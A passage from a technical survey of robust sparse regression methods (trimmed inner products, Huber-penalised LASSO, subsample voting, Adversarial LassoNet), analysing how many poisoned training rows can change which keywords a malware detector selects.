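Chen and colleagues also prove that a single row can defeat LASSO and any other method that minimises a convex loss under a convex limit on the weights, provided that the limit treats all features alike. The attacker picks k irrelevant features and constructs a false model that gives them the true weights of the k relevant ones. She then adds a row with zeros for the relevant features, very large values for the irrelevant ones, and the label that the false model predicts. The false model satisfies the limit and fits the row perfectly, whereas any model that uses only the relevant features predicts zero and makes a very large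 error. As with the breakdown point, this requires unlimited values. The one-row attack therefore does not work on a detector that caps its keyword counts and uses labels of +1 and −1, but the theorem does not show that such a detector is safe from fifteen rows.

### Trimming the products for each feature

In *Robust Sparse Regression under Adversarial Corruption* (2013), Chen and colleagues limit the effect of corrupted records on each feature separately. LASSO and related methods use the data through inner products such as x_j·y, which sum one product per record. The trimmed inner product drops the n₁ products with the largest absolute values and sums the rest, where n₁ is an upper limit on the number of corrupted records. Their simplest algorithm computes the trimmed inner product of each feature with the labels and selects the k features with the largest results. They also use trimmed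 inner products in LASSO, and *Robust Elastic Net Regression* (Liu, 2015) uses them in the elastic net.

Trimming is good at removing a few extreme products and useless against many ordinary ones. Take λ = 20 and a feature whose honest correlation with the residuals is 16. The owner trims ten products. Among the honest products, the ten largest have sizes between 2 and 3, some positive and some negative, and roughly cancel out:

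| Injected rows | Product of each | Ordinary correlation | Trimmed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16 | about 16 |
| 1 | 100 | 116 | about 16 |
| 10 | 5 | 66 | about 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 21 | about 21 |
| 10 | 1 | 26 | about 26 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 35 | about 35 |

The owner trims the row with a product of 100. The ten rows with products of 1 all survive, because the ten largest products come from honest rows and the owner trims those instead. Trimming therefore limits how much each injected row can add. Chen and colleagues' proof uses the fact that an injected product survives only if it is no larger than the honest products that the owner trimmed in its place.

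The ceiling does little to keep out a feature that is already close to entering. The feature at 16 still enters with five unit rows, or with three if the attacker knows that products of 1.9 will survive trimming. Trimming matters more for a feature that starts at 3, because it raises the number of rows the attacker needs from one with a product of 18 to nine with products of 1.9. If the owner already caps feature values so that no product exceeds 1, trimming adds nothing in either case.

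The guarantee holds if n₁/n is below a constant divided by √k log p, where n₁ is the number of corrupted records and p is the number of features. The uncorrupted feature values must be independent with mean zero, and each relevant weight must be large enough to distinguish from the noise. Under these conditions, the algorithm selects exactly the relevant features with high probability, even if the attacker corrupts different records in different columns so that almost every record contains a corrupted value.

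With ten relevant features among 5,000, 1/(√k log p) is 3.7%. Chen and colleagues do not state the constant, so the real figure could be much lower. They describe their method as stronger than the exhaustive search, and for very large k it is, because √k grows more slowly than k. But at k = 10, the search is proven to fail only when there are at least 32 corrupted rows for every 100 honest ones. If the constant is 1, the trimmed method compares favourably only with more than a thousand relevant features.

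Their simulation gives better evidence for problems of ordinary size. It used 1,600 honest records and 4,000 features, ten of them relevant. The corrupted rows paired false features that already fitted the honest data fairly well with labels that contradicted the true weights. Trimmed products found more of the relevant features than LASSO and a Huber-type method, especially with many corrupted rows, although the researchers had tuned both competitors for the smallest possible error. Above about 4% corruption, the competitors returned weights close to zero. Shrinking the largest feature values beforehand, or discarding the rows with the most such values, hardly helped.

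### Later methods with polynomial running time

The exhaustive search takes exponential time. Later researchers looked for methods that run in polynomial time and tolerate more corruption than 1/√k. They made progress most easily by assuming that the attacker can change only the labels.

Dalalyan and Thompson (2019), in *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using l1-penalized Huber's M-estimator*, give every record an extra weight of its own, which can absorb an error in its label, and put a LASSO penalty on these weights too. If a label is wildly wrong, paying the penalty for one extra weight is cheaper than distorting the whole model. The result is mathematically the same as Huber regression with a LASSO penalty. For Gaussian features, its error in the weights is at most about

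σ(√(s log p / n) + o log n / n)

times a constant, where s is the number of relevant features, o the number of corrupted labels and σ the size of the noise. Up to the logarithms, no method can do better. Dalalyan and Thompson acknowledge that their constants are too large to be of practical use.

Karmalkar and Price (2019), in *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression*, minimise absolute errors instead. For Gaussian features, they prove that this works when the attacker corrupts less than about 23.9% of the labels, and that this algorithm fails above that share.

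These theorems don't cover unit rows, but Huber regression still makes them less effective because it caps the residual in each record's contribution to a correlation. With a cap of 0.5, a unit row adds 0.5 instead of 1, so the attacker needs nine rows instead of five for the feature at 16. An attacker who can raise the feature value can undo this, which is why the theorems exclude corrupted features.

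Methods that allow for corrupted features mostly use gradients. An ordinary gradient method for sparse regression starts with all weights at zero. At each step, it moves every weight in proportion to its feature's correlation with the current residuals, then sets all but the largest few weights back to zero. An attacker can distort this correlation because it is again a sum of one product per record, so the robust versions replace it with an estimate that is harder to distort. *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* (2019) trims the products at every step. The error that corruption adds to each step grows with √k times the corrupted share times log(nd), where d is the number of features. This gives about the same limit as Chen and colleagues' method.

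In *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020) removed the dependence on k. Their method tolerates a constant fraction of corrupted records with arbitrary features and labels, and they describe it as the first to do so in high dimensions. According to *RobustLDS* (2026), the method estimates each gradient with a relaxed form of robust principal component analysis, followed by thresholding and filtering. These filters look for directions in which the records' gradients vary more than they should, because a few records can shift an average far only if they lie far from it.

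Suppose 300 honest products average close to zero and have a variance of 1. Adding one row with a product of 100 raises the variance to about 34, which any filter would detect. Adding ten rows with products of 1 instead leaves the variance at almost exactly 1, because these rows don't lie far from the honest ones, but it still adds 10 to the correlation. A method that tolerates a constant share of corruption therefore limits the error without eliminating it.

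*RobustLDS* (October 2026) also covers a 2025 analysis of Huber regression, least trimmed squares and absolute-error regression when a fraction ε of whole records is corrupted. With m samples and d features, the error of Huber regression is at most about √(d/m) + √ε, up to logarithmic factors. The analysis assumes uncorrelated features and certain stability conditions, which must rule out rows like the one that defeats every convex method. The bound also grows with the total number of features rather than the number of relevant ones. For the PDF detector, with 114 features and 300 files, the first term alone is 0.62.

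### Small errors and the right features

These guarantees concern different things, and only one of them is about the selected set:

| Method | What the attacker may corrupt | Share tolerated | What the theorem limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse LTS | Whole records | About 25% with the recommended setting | Weights stay finite |
| Trimmed inner products | Whole records | Of the order of 1/(√k log p) | Selected set is correct |
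| Absolute-error regression | Labels | 23.9% | Error in the weights |
| Huber regression with LASSO penalty | Labels | Of the order of 1/log n | Error in the weights |
| Trimmed gradients | Whole records | Of the order of 1/(√k log(nd)) | Error in the weights |
| Liu, Shen and colleagues' method | Whole records | A constant | Error in the weights |

TRIM could achieve its 1% result even if an attack swapped one keyword for a near-duplicate, because such a swap hardly changes the prediction error. Deng and colleagues would count the same swap as a successful attack, since their standard is whether the selected set changes at all.

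A limit on the error in the weights is stronger, because it rules out the swap if the weight that moves is large. It can also guarantee a correct selection. Suppose the theorem guarantees that no weight is off by more than 0.05. An owner who keeps only the features with estimated weights above 0.05 will keep every feature whose true weight is above 0.1 and drop every irrelevant one. Features with true weights between 0 and 0.1 may be kept or dropped, and an attacker would target those. With an error of √ε, 5% corruption extends this uncertain range to 0.45, which could include every feature in a detector with many weak ones.

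The theorems about selection require strong signals because no method can tell a weak relevant feature from an irrelevant one if the attacker controls enough records to account for the difference between them. A guarantee for strong features is still useful because it means the attacker cannot remove the most important keywords. It doesn't prevent her from adding a keyword of her own with a small weight unless the owner also applies a threshold.

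### Keyword counts and yes-or-no features

The theorems assume that uncorrupted features follow a Gaussian distribution or another distribution with similarly thin tails. Capped keyword counts technically satisfy this assumption, since any bounded variable has thin tails. Three other assumptions are more problematic.

Chen and colleagues' simplest algorithm assumes that features are independent. It ranks features by their trimmed product with the labels, which is close to the true weight under this assumption. If two keywords are near-duplicates, both products are large even if only one keyword has any weight in the true model. The algorithm then selects both and may leave out a weaker keyword that carries separate information.

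The theorems also assume a linear model, in which a label is a weighted sum of features plus noise that doesn't depend on them. Labels that can only be +1 or −1 cannot fit this model, because the size of the error depends on the prediction. Trimmed logistic regression suits such labels better.

The most serious problem is that keywords are rare. If a keyword occurs in 10 of 300 files, its product is zero in the other 290. An owner who trims the 15 largest products removes all ten nonzero ones, so the trimmed correlation is zero no matter how well the keyword identifies malware. In Monarch's training set of 400,000 pages, trimming 5% would remove every token that occurs on 20,000 pages or fewer. Centring the columns, as the theory requires, doesn't help, because the files that contain a rare keyword still have by far the largest products.

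Trimming can even help the attacker. Suppose the keyword's ten honest products are all 0.9, so that its correlation is 9, and λ = 3. The attacker adds 15 files that contain the keyword and carry the label "harmless", with products of −0.8. The ordinary correlation falls to −3, and the keyword drops out of the model. An owner who correctly guesses that 15 records are corrupted trims the 15 products with the largest absolute values, which are all ten honest ones and five of the attacker's. The attacker's other ten remain, so the correlation is −8, and the keyword enters the model as a sign that a file is harmless.

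An owner could avoid this by trimming only features that are common enough, or by trimming a share of each feature's non-zero products, though the published guarantees don't cover either variant. Sparse LTS handles rare keywords somewhat better because it discards records based on their residuals, whether or not they contain a particular keyword. But like outlier filters, it may also discard the first samples of a new type of malware.

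### Voting across separate groups of records

Smith and Thakurta's method of voting over subsamples, described earlier, avoids assumptions about how the data are distributed. If the subsamples don't overlap, a simple guarantee against injected samples follows from counting. The owner splits the records into groups, runs LASSO on each and keeps the features that more than half of the groups select. An injected record goes into one group, so it can change at most one vote for each feature. (This assumes that adding a record does not move honest ones to other groups. The owner can ensure this by assigning each record according to its own contents and a secret key.)

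With 30,000 files split into 100 groups of 300, an attacker needs at least 40 injected files to remove a keyword that 90 groups select, and at least 41, only about 0.14% of the data, to add one that ten groups select. The real number should be higher, because one file will rarely change a group's selection. With λ = 3 in each group, adding a feature may take up to seven unit rows per group, or 287 for 41 groups. Adding it to a single LASSO fit on all the files, with λ = 30, would take at most 61 rows. At 5% poisoning, however, the vote protects no better than a single fit.

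Near-duplicate features can still split the vote, so a few files determine which one is selected. A keyword that occurs in one file in a thousand is absent from about three-quarters of the groups, so it cannot win a majority.

### Adversarial LassoNet

Some newer methods are designed to select features reliably under a different kind of disturbance. *Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds on LassoNet, a neural network with a direct linear connection from each feature to the output. LassoNet applies a LASSO-type penalty to these direct connections, and the network can use a feature only if its direct connection has a non-zero weight. LassoNet therefore selects features as LASSO does while fitting a more flexible model.

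For each record, the adversarial version computes the small change in feature values that would raise the loss most, then trains on a mixture of the original and altered records. The idea is that these changes will tend to affect features more if they are linked to the label only by accident, and the penalty will then remove those features.

Huang and colleagues tested it on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is linked to the label in the training data and the link changes in the test data. Accuracy on the test data rose from 47.3% to 51.7%, with almost the same number of features. They also trained each network several times from different random starting points and compared the selected features with the Jaccard index, the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index rose from 0.456 to 0.519, which for sets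 of equal size means that two runs shared 68% of their features instead of 63%.

The other main test used 87 lung cancer screening samples, each with 1,264 measurements from a light-scattering technique. Accuracy rose from 72.1% with LassoNet to 76.4% with the new method, a gain of 4.3 percentage points, although the abstract gives 5.3%. This is weak evidence. The new method used 256 features and LassoNet only 119, and when Huang and colleagues limited both to about 120, the new method did slightly worse. The test set also had only about 17 people, so one person's result changes accuracy by nearly six points. LassoNet's figures are also inconsistent, because its accuracy is below both its sensitivity (85.7%) and its specificity (77.8%), and on a single test set it would have to lie between them.

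None of these experiments involves injected samples. The training step protects against small changes to the feature values of correctly labeled records. In their work on robust regression, Xu and colleagues showed that ordinary LASSO already protects against similar changes. The training step would treat an injected file with a false label like any other file, so the method would also learn to keep that wrong label stable under small changes.
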